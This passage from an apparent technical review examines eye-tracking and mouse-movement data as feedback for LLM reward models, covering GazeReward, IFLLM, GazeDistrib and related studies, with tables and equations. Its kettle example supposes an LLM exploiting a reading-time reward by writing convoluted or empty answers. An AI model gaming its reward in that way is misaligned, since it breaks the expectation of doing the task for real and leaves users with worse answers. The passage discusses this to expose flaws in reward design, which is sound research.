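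Lopez-Cardona and colleagues then repeated the comparison with predicted gaze. Their prediction model had learned from recordings of people reading ordinary sentences, and it received each answer without the prompt. They ran both comparisons on all the answers and on a smaller set of 107 pairs that they call unanimous. Negative numbers again mean that preferred answers got less time or fewer fixations:

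| Measure per word | Recorded, all pairs | Predicted, all pairs | Recorded, "unanimous" pairs | Predicted, "unanimous" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.26 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| First fixation duration | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.25 | −0.01 (not significant) |

The paper first describes the unanimous pairs as those on which all three readers agreed, but a later caption describes them only as pairs that three people read. The number of pairs fits the caption. If each reader judged a random two thirds of the 360 prompts, all three would have judged (2/3)³ × 360, or about 107.

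None of the predicted differences is significant for these 107 pairs. For first fixations, the predicted and recorded differences are practically the same (−0.19 and −0.20), although the first just misses the usual significance threshold and the second just passes it. The prediction model's only input is the text, so its difference must come from the wording, and the recorded difference may well come from there too. For total reading time and the number of fixations, the recorded differences are much larger than the predicted ones. If gaze contains information about how readers react to what an answer says, it is more likely to be in these two measures, and the predictions leave most of it out.

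### Why studies disagree about the sign

Papadopoulos and colleagues found the opposite with AI-generated images, where people looked longer at the image they later chose. Chang and colleagues expected the same of chatbot answers. Differences in what each study measured and how people viewed the items largely explain the contradiction.

The same gaze recordings can show more total time on one answer but more time per word on another. Suppose a preferred answer has 70 words and a rejected one has 50, and people spend 0.25 seconds per word on the first and 0.28 on the second. The preferred answer then gets 17.5 seconds in total and the rejected one gets 14. The preferred answers in OASST-ETC were much longer than the rejected ones, so they probably got more total time too.

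The meaning of a long look also depends on how the items are presented. When two images are side by side, looking at one takes time away from the other. People look back and forth as they compare, and can linger on the one they like. Answers shown one after another don't compete for attention in this way. People have to read each answer to judge it, and reading takes up most of the time. They can grasp the gist of an image at a glance, so they choose how to spend much of the remaining time. A developer who applies a rule from side-by-side images to answers read in sequence could therefore treat longer looks as a sign of preference when they indicate the opposite.

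A simple equation shows how both results can be correct. Write the gaze time G on an item as a weighted sum:

$$G = aQ + b_1C_1 + b_2C_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here, Q is the quality of the item, C₁, C₂ and so on are confounds such as length and difficulty, and ε is noise, which includes random tracker error. The weight a is how much gaze time changes when quality changes and everything else stays the same, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the corresponding weights for the confounds. Real gaze won't follow a straight-line formula exactly, but this one is enough to show the problem.

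A study that compares good and bad items does not measure a. It measures whether G and Q rise together, which their covariance expresses. If the noise is unrelated to quality, this is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(G,Q) = a\operatorname{Var}(Q) + b_1\operatorname{Cov}(C_1,Q) + b_2\operatorname{Cov}(C_2,Q) + \dots$$

Differences in length and difficulty can determine whether people appear to look longer at better or worse answers. Suppose quality has no direct effect on gaze, but each word takes 0.25 seconds to read and good answers are on average 20 words longer. People will then look at good answers for an average of 5 seconds longer. Dividing total time by the number of words removes most of the effect of length, but not the effect of difficulty. If the bad answers are harder to read, people will spend more time per word on them.

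The covariances also depend on which answers people read, because they describe how length and difficulty varied with quality in those answers. An LLM in training can produce long, bad answers of a kind that was rare in that collection, and the old relationship may not hold for them.

### Three answers and two signs

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and a developer rewards the LLM according to how long the user looks at its answer. The LLM could write a clear explanation, a convoluted one, or five words that say nothing useful:

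| Answer | Words | Reading time (s) | Time per word (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Convoluted | 120 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Empty | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Rewarding total reading time favours the convoluted answer. Rewarding time per word does too, because that answer's sentences are harder to follow. The results from OASST-ETC might lead the developer to reward short reading times instead, but then the empty answer would score highest on both measures.

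The clear answer never ranks first because it falls between the other two on both measures. If a reward only rises or only falls with reading time, a middle value can't score highest, however the developer adjusts the weights. A reward that peaked at 0.25 seconds per word would pick the clear answer here, but the developer would already have to know which answer was best to set that peak. The reward would also give its highest score to any nonsense that people read at that speed.

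Users' stated judgements can help show what the length of a look means. Suppose a user looks at one answer for 1 second, another for 40 seconds, and a clear answer for some time in between, then says that the clear answer was the most helpful. A reward model can learn from this that 40 seconds was too long for this question and 1 second too short. The model would need the question as well as the gaze data, since 40 seconds may be just right for an explanation of a tax form.

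### Is eye tracking free of human biases?

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues claim that eye tracking is free of human biases, but in the OASST-ETC paper they make the milder claim that it is "more robust against cognitive biases".

Gaze is harder to adjust for the sake of appearances than an answer on a form. A person can press a thumbs-up to be polite, but can't easily plan the length of several hundred fixations that each last a quarter of a second. People don't even have an accurate picture of their own reading. Rayner notes that readers often feel they can see a whole line or page clearly, although they take in only a small stretch of it at a time.

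But this removes only one kind of bias. If bias means anything that consistently pushes a measure away from the quality it stands for, every confound in the equation is a bias, and several come from the readers. In OASST-ETC, average reading time per word ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 seconds across groups of three readers. The groups read different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but reading habits probably contribute too. All the readers had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught mainly in English, so a reward based on their gaze would reflect how highly educated people read.

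The study also can't show that gaze is less biased than stated judgements, because it evaluates gaze by comparing it with those judgements. When a reader spends longer on an answer that the volunteers preferred, the volunteers may have been biased, or the answer may have had harder words. A fairer test would start with answers whose quality is known, such as correct solutions to a problem, and add something that should not matter, such as a paragraph of padding. Researchers could then see whether the padding changes people's ratings more than it changes their gaze. Total dwell time would do badly in this test, since reading the padding takes time even for people who then mark the answer down.

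## Predicting preferences from recorded gaze

Readers in OASST-ETC spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers, but the difference only appeared when researchers averaged over hundreds of pairs. A developer who wants to train on gaze has to work out what one person thought of one answer from a single recording, which is harder. Researchers have attempted this since the early 2000s, first with search results and more recently with AI-generated images and chatbot answers.

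### Guessing whether a document was relevant

Developers can improve a search engine if they know which results people found relevant, but users rarely say. Salojärvi, Puolamäki and colleagues were among the first to try gaze instead. From 2003 they trained programs to predict relevance from people's eye movements over document titles, and later organised a research competition on the problem. *Implicit Estimation of Paragraph Relevance From Eye Movements* (Barz, Bhatti and Sonntag, 2022) reviews this work and later studies, which found that people tend to read relevant documents continuously and skim irrelevant ones.

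Buscher, Dengel and van Elst (2008), in *Query expansion using gaze-based feedback on the subdocument level*, used eye tracking to record which passages a person had read, then used those passages to add words to the person's searches and reorder the results. The results were about 32 per cent more accurate than those from a method that used whole documents. But Buscher, van Elst and Dengel (2009), in *Segment-level display time as implicit feedback*, tested 32 people and found that timing how long each part of a document was on the screen worked as well as eye tracking. Display time is a much cruder record of reading, but collecting it requires no special equipment.

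How far gaze beats chance depends on how different the documents are. Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) showed people a question such as "Where is the headquarters of OPEC located?" followed by a short news article, and asked whether the article contained the answer. Some articles did, some were on the right topic but lacked the answer, and some were about something else entirely. Barz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 new readers. In both studies, a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases) had to predict each reader's verdict from their eye movements. The figures below average the accuracy on articles that readers judged relevant and on those they judged irrelevant, so guessing gives 50 per cent:

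| Articles | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Barz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| With the answer, or off topic | 84% | 68.3% |
| On topic, but without the answer | 59% | 50.9% |
| All | 73% | 60.5% |

The first row also leaves out cases where the reader's verdict was wrong. In Barz and colleagues' data, gaze helped distinguish articles that answered the question from articles about something else, but it did not help predict whether a reader believed that an on-topic article contained the answer. The second task is closer to what a chatbot developer needs, because two answers to the same prompt are usually both on topic.

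Even the better figures may be too high. All of Barz and colleagues' readers saw the same 12 articles with the same questions, and the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test data. The classifier could therefore be trained and tested on different people's readings of the same article. If one article was longer than the rest and happened to contain the answer, the classifier could learn that many fixations mean "relevant", which wouldn't help with a new article. When the researchers moved on to Wikipedia articles of five to seven paragraphs, which readers had to scroll through, accuracy was 57 per cent at best.

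### Choosing between two images

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave 30 people a task that closely resembles how developers collect preferences for training. Each person saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, for a total of 1,800 choices. They saw a text prompt with each pair and pressed the left or right arrow key to pick an image. They had no time limit and took 11 seconds per choice on average. The researchers avoided images with obvious defects, so the differences were mostly subtle.

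People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13. They also made more fixations on the chosen image (10.7 against 9.7) and returned to it more often (3.3 times against 2.9). Papadopoulos and colleagues report d = 0.99 for the difference in dwell time. As with answer length in OASST-ETC, d is this large for a gap of only 0.17 seconds because they averaged each person's trials before calculating it.

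They then trained a classifier to predict each choice from 23 gaze features, such as the dwell time on each image and the number of switches between images. They tested it only on people whose recordings were not in the training data, which is stricter than the random split in the relevance study. All 23 features together predicted 75.1 per cent of choices correctly, and the location of the last fixation alone predicted 76 per cent. Without the last fixation, the other features predicted 67.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 61.2 to 74.0). The location of the first fixation did not predict the choice.

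### How much of the prediction is the act of choosing?

The last fixation predicts the choice well because of the gaze cascade, a drift of gaze towards the option that a person is about to choose. Shimojo and colleagues described it in 2003, and later experiments have found it in many kinds of decision. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' data, people looked about equally at the two images until roughly one second before they pressed the key. When they pressed it, they were looking at the chosen image about 80 per cent of the time.

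This is of little use to a developer who is already asking people to choose, because the key press shows the choice a fraction of a second later. Gaze would be more useful if it revealed the preference earlier. Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6 per cent as a sign that it does, but they removed the last fixation only as a separate feature, and the dwell times and other counts still include the final second.

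As a rough calculation, suppose the share of looking that goes to the chosen image rises steadily from 50 to 80 per cent over the last second. It then averages 65 per cent, against 35 per cent for the other image. If people look at the images for that whole second, the chosen one gains 0.30 seconds, almost twice the 0.17-second gap that the researchers found over the entire trial. But people spent a good part of each trial reading the prompt or moving their eyes, and only about 40 per cent of it fixating on the images. At that rate, the last second would still produce a gap of 0.12 seconds, so it could account for most of the difference in dwell time, and perhaps all of it.

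The number of visits to each image also reveals the last fixation. If a person's eyes only move back and forth between the images, and they start and end on the same image, that image gets one more visit than the other. For example, looking left, right, then left again gives the left image two visits and the right image one. If they start on one image and end on the other, the visits are equal. A classifier can therefore work out the last location from the first location and the number of visits. Glances at the prompt weaken this relationship but don't remove it. A fairer test would cut the last second or two from every recording and recalculate all the features.

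Another way to separate preference from choosing is to record people's gaze before asking them anything. In *Image preference estimation with a data-driven approach*, Sugano, Ozaki and colleagues first let 14 people look at 80 pairs of photographs for 10 seconds each, with no instructions. The participants then chose between the images in 400 other pairs, before returning to the first 80 and saying which they preferred. The researchers report that throughout their experiments, a classifier trained on gaze predicted preferences better than a rule that picked the image viewed for longer. This suggests that gaze contains some information about preference even when people aren't about to press a key. However, they trained a separate classifier for each person, so a developer would need many labelled choices from every user.

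Papadopoulos and colleagues call it premature to train reward models on gaze alone, in place of choices. Gaze predicts preferences only modestly well, they argue, and the gaze cascade starts so late that using it is hardly quicker than asking people what they prefer.

### How sure people were

They consider gaze more promising as a measure of confidence. After each choice, participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the researchers tried to distinguish the high ratings from the other two. The number of times people switched their gaze between the images predicted this with 66.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "not high". People also switched more often per second when they were unsure (0.38 times at low confidence and 0.31 at high), so the result isn't only due to uncertain choices taking longer.

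A developer could use this to give doubtful choices less weight. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, answer A scored 3, answer B scored 2, and the reward model received a penalty of 1.31 if the person chose B. If the person had looked back and forth between the answers a lot before choosing, the developer could halve the penalty to about 0.66, so the reward model would adjust less to a choice that may have been a guess. The developer wouldn't have to decide whether a long look is a good sign, because the person's stated choice still determines which answer should score higher.

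This may not require an eye tracker, because any website can record response time. Response time alone reached 58.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.1, but accuracy depends on where the classifier sets the threshold between confident and unsure. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the probability that the classifier ranks a random high-confidence choice above a random uncertain one. It was 0.70 for switches and 0.66 for response time. The experiment also doesn't establish that confident choices are better training data, since a person can be confident about an image because they overlooked a flaw, such as a sixth finger.

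### Gaze and mouse movements on chatbot answers

Some researchers have gone on to train language models with recorded gaze. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Kiegeland and colleagues used eye tracking to build pairs of texts for DPO, to train a model to generate text with a given sentiment. In their work on good and bad sentences, Bondar and colleagues added gaze to the DPO penalty itself. Both tasks are narrower than answering whatever a user asks.

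Chang and colleagues came closer to ordinary chatbot use with IFLLM. Online workers picked a topic they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions. For the main part of the dataset, two different LLMs answered each question side by side, and the worker said which answer was better. Meanwhile, the website recorded the worker's mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second. This produced 695 pairs of answers with a stated preference.

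The researchers turned each recording into features such as how long the worker looked at each answer and the furthest character they reached. They trained a random forest, which builds many small decision trees and combines their predictions. One tree might split first on whether the worker got further through the left answer than the right, then on whether the mouse spent more time on the left. To test the forest, they divided the pairs into five parts and predicted the preferences in each part with a forest trained on the other four.

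A small language model that saw only the question and the two answers predicted 55 per cent of the preferences correctly. The random forest reached 60.9 per cent with gaze, 62.7 with mouse data and 64.2 with both. Larger models also predicted poorly from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on these data, got 53 per cent. Chang and colleagues explain that all the answers came from capable LLMs and that the workers knew little about the topics, so there were few obvious mistakes to base a preference on.

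These comparisons change more than one thing at a time. Every version of the random forest could also use text features such as the length of the answers, so "gaze" here means gaze and text features without the mouse. The text model was a different kind of program from the forest. When Chang and colleagues added gaze and mouse features to the text model, it reached 59 per cent, less than the forest did with gaze and no mouse.

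The way they selected features may also have inflated the results. They first trained a random forest on all 695 pairs, kept the 50 features it relied on most, and only then divided the pairs into five parts for testing, so the pairs in each test part had already helped to decide which features to keep. This is a problem when there are many features, because some will match the preferences by luck. The average reading position in 20 time windows, for two answers and two signals, alone makes 80 features. A forest that used all the features got 60.7 per cent. Some of the increase to 64.2 per cent may be real, since removing useless features can help, but this design can't show how much.

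The mouse has advantages over a webcam in this set-up. The website can track the mouse's exact position, while WebGazer's estimate of gaze can be off by several centimetres. Workers also had to move the mouse onto a long answer to scroll through it, so its position showed how far they had read. Mouse and gaze moved together for medium and long answers but only weakly for short ones, for which the random forest relied more on gaze.

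As with the image pairs, some of the signal may come from the act of choosing. The workers had to move the mouse to the questions below the answers to give their verdict. Chang and colleagues estimated when this happened and excluded that period from some features, but other features cover the whole recording.

Preferences are also easier to predict from side-by-side comparisons than from what a chatbot developer normally has, one reader's response to one answer. When Chang and colleagues used both signals to predict workers' ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, they explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. They think this is partly because workers used the scale differently from one another and rarely changed their rating within a session.

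### From predicted preferences to better answers

Chang and colleagues then tested whether these predictions could improve an LLM. They took eight small models and trained each to imitate the answers in the dataset. Next, they used a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs where the predicted preference is confident. For each of 300 new prompts, GPT-4.1 mini, another LLM, scored the model's answers before and after DPO from 1 to 10. The gain is the average increase in this score across all eight models:

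| Source of the preferences used in DPO | Accuracy of prediction | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | not a prediction | 0.108 |
| Text | 55.5% | 0.122 |
| Text model with gaze and mouse | 59.0% | 0.196 |
| Random forest, gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.111 |
| Random forest, mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.345 |
| Random forest, gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.189 |

Chang and colleagues write in their abstract that implicit feedback raised accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent and nearly tripled the improvement from DPO. These two results come from different systems. The 64 per cent comes from the forest with gaze, which improved the score by only 0.19. The near-tripling, from 0.12 to 0.35, comes from the forest without gaze.

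The gains in the table don't rise with accuracy. The other rows all try to predict the workers' stated preferences, so those preferences count as 100 per cent accurate, yet they produced the smallest gain. Chang and colleagues attribute this to missing information about confidence. The workers said which answer they preferred but not how sure they were, so the researchers had to use ordinary DPO, which treats every pair alike. Because the predicted preferences were used with a different training method, the table can't show whether the preferences or the method caused the smaller gain.

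Confidence could also explain how a more accurate predictor ends up training a worse model. In an invented example, one predictor is right on 64 of 100 pairs, but on only 12 of the 20 where it is most confident. Another is right on 63 pairs, including 18 of its most confident 20. The second will probably be better for training, because the confident pairs count most. Chang and colleagues don't report how accurate each predictor was when it was confident.

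### Did gaze make the training worse?

Chang and colleagues suspect that the random forest with both signals overfitted, learning from noise in the gaze data, and that this especially hurt its predictions for longer answers. The results by length partly fit this explanation. For short answers, the gain was about the same with the mouse alone (0.22) as with both signals (0.20). With both signals, the gain was lower for medium answers (0.13, against 0.39 with the mouse alone) and for long ones (0.23 against 0.43).

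Overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new pairs, however, and here accuracy rose from 62.7 to 64.2 per cent when gaze was included. The feature selection might explain the contradiction, since gaze features that matched the test pairs by luck would raise the accuracy without helping the LLMs. The 1.5-point rise could also easily be chance, because each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

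Chance could also have produced the difference in gains. The standard error of each gain is about 0.053. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.053^2 + 0.054^2} \approx 0.076$$

The difference between 0.345 and 0.189 is 0.156, or about two standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance around 4 per cent of the time, but the table allows 15 comparisons between rows, so one such gap would not be surprising. The standard errors also seem to reflect only how much scores vary between answers. If Chang and colleagues repeated the training with a different random starting point, the results might change by more than these standard errors.

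The results for the individual models are consistent with this. The mouse signal alone gave a larger gain than both signals together in five of the eight models and a smaller gain in three, which is close to what chance would produce. The difference between mouse and gaze is much clearer. The mouse gave a larger gain in all eight models, and the difference was 0.234, about three standard errors. The models aren't eight independent tests, since they all trained on the same preferences, but the consistency makes luck a less likely explanation.

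Mouse data were probably more useful than webcam gaze in this experiment, and it is unclear whether adding gaze to the mouse data did any harm. Gaze without the mouse data predicted preferences better than text did, but gave no more improvement. A laboratory eye tracker might do better than a webcam, but the experiment doesn't show by how much, and developers can't give one to every user.

### An AI judge and a single round of training

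All of the gains depend on GPT-4.1 mini's judgement. Chang and colleagues checked it against people, but only on 30 prompts and one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, with two workers per answer. The workers scored the model's answers 0.383 higher after training with both gaze and mouse signals. For training with text, the paper gives a change of −0.051 in one table and −0.407 in another, though the second figure appears to come from a different question. On either figure, the workers favoured gaze and mouse over text.

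Over all 300 prompts, though, the AI judge had ranked these two the other way round for the same model, with a gain of 0.54 for text and 0.38 for both signals. The workers may have had different standards, or 30 prompts may be too few. The workers' overall scores also correlated weakly with each other, at about 0.25 to 0.35. Above all, the workers never compared answers from the mouse-only version, so its gain of 0.345 has no human check.

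Chang and colleagues also collected the recordings only once and trained on that fixed set of answers. Nobody recorded how people read the trained models' answers, so it isn't known whether people looked at them for longer, or whether looking was still linked to liking. The researchers hope that better answers will attract more users, whose behaviour will provide more training data, but they did not test this.

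The random forest can't score an answer until someone has read it with the eye tracker running, so every round of training would need new recordings. Scoring even one answer from each of the eight models to each of the 300 test prompts would take 2,400 recordings.

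## Reward models that use predicted gaze

Most reward models that use gaze rely on predicted gaze, because recording new readers for every round of training would take a lot of time. The predictions come from a predictor, a model that estimates reading times from the text alone. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mention two other reasons for using one, the cost of accurate eye trackers and people's privacy.

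### Learning to predict reading times

A predictor learns from a corpus, here a collection of texts with the eye movements of people who read them. It receives a text and puts out one or more numbers for each word, and training adjusts it to bring these numbers closer to the recorded ones. After that, it needs only text. GazeReward uses two predictors that other researchers designed:

| | Huang and Hollenstein (2023) | Li and Rudzicz (2021) |
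|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.5 million | 125 million |
| Predictions | total reading time | total reading time, first fixation duration, go-past time, number of fixations, share of readers who fixate the word |
| Corpora | Dundee, GECO, ZuCo 1, ZuCo 2 | ZuCo 1, ZuCo 2, Provo |
| Readers in these corpora | 73 | 114 |

Both predictors are far smaller than the reward models in this work, which have seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

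The corpora are small too. Dundee has about 59,000 words but 20 readers, and Provo has 84 readers but fewer than 2,700 words. Li and Rudzicz started from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so it only had to learn about reading from the corpora. Even so, the model's estimates of the share of readers who fixate a word are off by about 11 percentage points on average.

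Huang and Hollenstein's predictor estimates a numbered group for each reading time instead of a value in milliseconds. Because reading times differ between corpora, Huang and Hollenstein divided each one by the average for its corpus. They then sorted the results into groups of nearly equal size, numbered from shortest to longest, and trained the predictor on the group numbers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues believe this is partly why the predictor worked well for them.

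Both predictors model something like an average reader. They give an answer the same numbers whether its reader is a chemist or a schoolchild, and whether or not the reader likes it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also acknowledge that the corpora are small and weren't collected for this purpose. The predictors learned how people read ordinary English texts, and GazeReward applies them to chatbot answers.

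### How GazeReward works

GazeReward scores an answer in four steps:

1. The predictor receives the prompt and the answer, and gives each token (a word or part of a word) between one and five gaze values.
2. A small network called the projector turns each token's gaze values into a vector, a list of numbers. The list is as long as the one the reward model uses to represent a token of text, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B.
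3. The software combines the gaze vectors with the text vectors.
4. The reward model processes the result and puts out a score.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on people's stated preferences. It updates the projector and parts of the reward model but keeps the gaze predictor's parameters fixed.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two ways to do step 3. GazeConcat puts the gaze vectors, with a marker at each end, in front of the text vectors, so the reward model receives a longer sequence. GazeAdd adds each gaze vector to its token's text vector. If a token's text vector starts with 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and its gaze vector starts with 0.1, 0.0 and −0.3, the reward model receives a vector that starts with 0.3, −0.5 and −0.2.

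GazeAdd needs exactly one gaze vector for each text token, but the predictor and the reward model split words differently. Huang and Hollenstein's predictor divides "astrophotography" into three tokens, with reading times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. The reward model divides the same text into five tokens, one of which is a line break. The software adds the three values to get 32.88 and splits the total equally, so each of the five tokens, including the line break, gets a reading time of 6.58.

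As with recorded gaze, the reward model learns from the stated preferences whether long reading times count for or against an answer, and this can vary from word to word.

### How much accuracy improved

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of human preferences. From OASST1 they used 6,567 pairs of answers for training and 416 for testing. From HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated answers for helpfulness, they used 5,938 and 364. They also tested the models trained on OASST1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. The table compares each text-only model with the best version that used predicted gaze, and shows how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score:

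| Reward model built from | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

The accuracy gains of over 10 per cent mentioned in the paper's introduction are relative to the baseline. The largest gain on HelpSteer2 was from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent. This is a relative gain of 17 per cent and an absolute gain of 9.1 percentage points, or about 33 of the 364 test pairs.

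Picking the best version also makes the gains look larger. Llama-3-8B had six gaze versions, which used different predictors, measures and ways of combining the vectors. They averaged 69.8 per cent on OASST1 and 59.6 per cent on HelpSteer2, so the average gains were 4.3 and 6.3 points. But all 30 gaze versions across the three models and two collections did better than the matching text-only model, which luck in picking a version can't explain.

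The most striking result is Mistral's rise from 41.2 to 60.5 per cent on RewardBench with predicted gaze, but guessing would give 50 per cent. Over 2,985 pairs, 41.2 per cent is too low to be chance, so the text-only model must have learned something from OASST1 that misleads it on RewardBench. It may have learned to prefer longer answers, since the preferred answers in the OASST-ETC sample of OASST1 were much longer. Reversing all its choices would give 58.8 per cent, almost as much as predicted gaze did, so most of the 19-point rise reflects the baseline's low score. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low baselines to small models and small training sets.

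They left training an LLM with these reward models for future work. A reward model that ranks existing answers more accurately doesn't necessarily lead an LLM to write better ones.

### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

GazeReward gives a token only its own predicted reading time, but readers of English also take in up to 14 or 15 letters to the right of where they are looking, and three or four to the left. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each token's predicted total reading time over its neighbours before passing it to the projector:

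$$g_i = \sum_j T_j \, \frac{k_{j \to i}}{\sum_m k_{j \to m}}, \qquad k_{j \to i} = e^{-(i-j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here T_j is the predicted reading time of token j, and g_i is the new value for token i. The weight k gets smaller with distance from token j, and σ controls how quickly. σ equals σ_left for tokens to the left of j, and σ_right for j and the tokens to its right. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total reading time unchanged.

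Suppose the middle token of five has a predicted reading time of 300, with σ_left = 1 and σ_right = 2. The weights from left to right are 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.88 and 0.61. The 300 is split in proportion to these weights, so the five tokens receive 13, 56, 93, 82 and 56. The software does the same for every token and adds up what each one receives. Lee and colleagues trained the two values of σ along with the reward model.

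GazeConcat raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OASST1, averaged over six random seeds, from 69.2 to 74.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 59.5 to 62.6 per cent on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7 to 74.2 per cent on UltraFeedback, a much larger dataset.

The baseline in these comparisons is GazeReward without the spreading. Lee and colleagues did not run a text-only model, so their experiment shows that spreading improves on GazeReward but not how either method compares with using text alone. Their baseline of 69.2 per cent is close to the 69.3 per cent that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported for the same set-up, but its standard deviation across runs was 4.9 points, while the earlier paper gives a spread of 0.6. If text-only models vary as much from run to run, the earlier paper's text-only baselines, averaged over only three runs, are less certain than they look.

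Lee and colleagues also tested simpler ways of spreading the reading time:

| Spreading | Accuracy on OASST1 |
|---|---|
| None (GazeReward) | 69.2% |
| Equal shares over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% |
| Fixed curve, four times wider on the right | 71.5% |
| Learned curve, same width on both sides | 74.2% |
| Learned curve, separate widths | 74.8% |

A symmetrical curve did almost as well as an asymmetrical one, although the idea from reading research was that attention extends further to the right. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.9, and on HelpSteer2 the learned curve extended further to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading helps by smoothing out errors in individual predictions, which would also explain why accuracy varied less between runs. But smoothing alone isn't enough, since the fixed versions gained much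 less than the learned ones.

### Dividing a reward among words

In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) trained LLMs with a GazeReward-style reward model, a step that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had left open. They also tried a second use of gaze, which they call GazeDistrib. Although the title refers to human gaze, all the gaze in these experiments was predicted.

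GazeDistrib addresses a common difficulty in reinforcement learning. The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, so the LLM gets little guidance on which words earned it. GazeDistrib splits the score R among the answer's tokens according to their predicted total reading times t:

$$r_i = R \, \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

If a three-token answer scores 10 and its tokens have reading times of 1, 2 and 3, the tokens receive 0.9, 2.4 and 6.7 of that score. The split depends on the units of reading time. Doubling all three times would raise the last token's share of the score from 67 to 87 per cent, although its share of the reading time would stay the same.

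The shares always add up to R, so an LLM can't raise its total reward by using words that take longer to read. If R is negative, the words with the longest predicted reading times get most of the penalty. The stated preferences behind the reward model determine whether an answer is good, and predicted gaze only affects how the reward is divided among its words.

Galliamov and colleagues trained a LLaMA model on prompts from HH-RLHF, a preference collection from the AI company Anthropic, and a Mistral model on prompts from OASST2, another preference collection. A separate reward model, which none of the training runs used, scored the results. The final score in the table is the improvement over the starting model, averaged over three runs with different seeds:

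| Method | LLaMA: steps to converge | LLaMA: final score | Mistral: steps to converge | Mistral: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| GazeReward-style model | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Training with predicted gaze converged 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as training without it, or about 1.3 times as fast with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The final scores were similar, so predicted gaze saved computing time but did not clearly produce better models. A reward model, rather than people, scored the answers, and it matches human preferences on only 69 per cent of the HH-RLHF validation pairs.

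The faster training may have little to do with how people read. Galliamov and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Chan, Sun and colleagues that also sped up training, but without gaze data. It splits the score among tokens using the reward model's own attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the text. Galliamov and colleagues did not compare the two methods or try giving every token an equal share of the score.

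They suggest that GazeDistrib works by giving more reward to words that carry information. The predictor assigned average values of 0.27 to verbs and 0.23 to nouns, but only 0.04 to determiners such as "the". If this explains the speed-up, a simple rule that favours nouns and verbs might work as well.

### Two studies with recorded gaze

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (2024), Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues trained LLMs to write with a chosen sentiment, such as positive or negative, using DPO on pairs of texts built from eye-tracking data. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) calls this the first study to combine explicit feedback with feedback from gaze. Lee and colleagues describe the gaze data as human, so the data appear to have been recorded rather than predicted. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is specific to one task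 and dataset, and that its rules for ranking texts often make little use of what gaze could offer.

In AlEYEgnment, Bondar and colleagues used recordings from 38 people reading sentences from 153 pairs. One sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other was not, and each person read only one of the two. The researchers trained a Mistral model to pick the grammatical sentence, adding a gaze term to the usual DPO penalty:

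$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \cos(h_1, h_0)\,\lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

The vectors h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal representations of the two sentences, and their cosine is close to 1 when they are similar. The vectors g₁ and g₀ contain gaze measures for the two sentences, such as the number of fixations and the total reading time, and the double bars give the distance between them. The constant α weights the term. If the cosine is 0.8, a gaze distance of 3 gives a term of 2.4 before weighting, and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.4. The model therefore receives a larger penalty for representing two sentences similarly if people read them differently.

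The distance is the same whichever sentence took longer to read, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether a longer reading time counted for or against a sentence. The grammar labels determined which sentence the model should prefer.

They then tested the model on single sentences, without any gaze data. On sentences unlike those in training, it classified 79.3 per cent correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent after DPO on text alone and 72.9 per cent before any training. When the extra term included the cosine but not the gaze distance, accuracy was 73.7 per cent. Gaze seems to help. However, the distances also change the size of the extra penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

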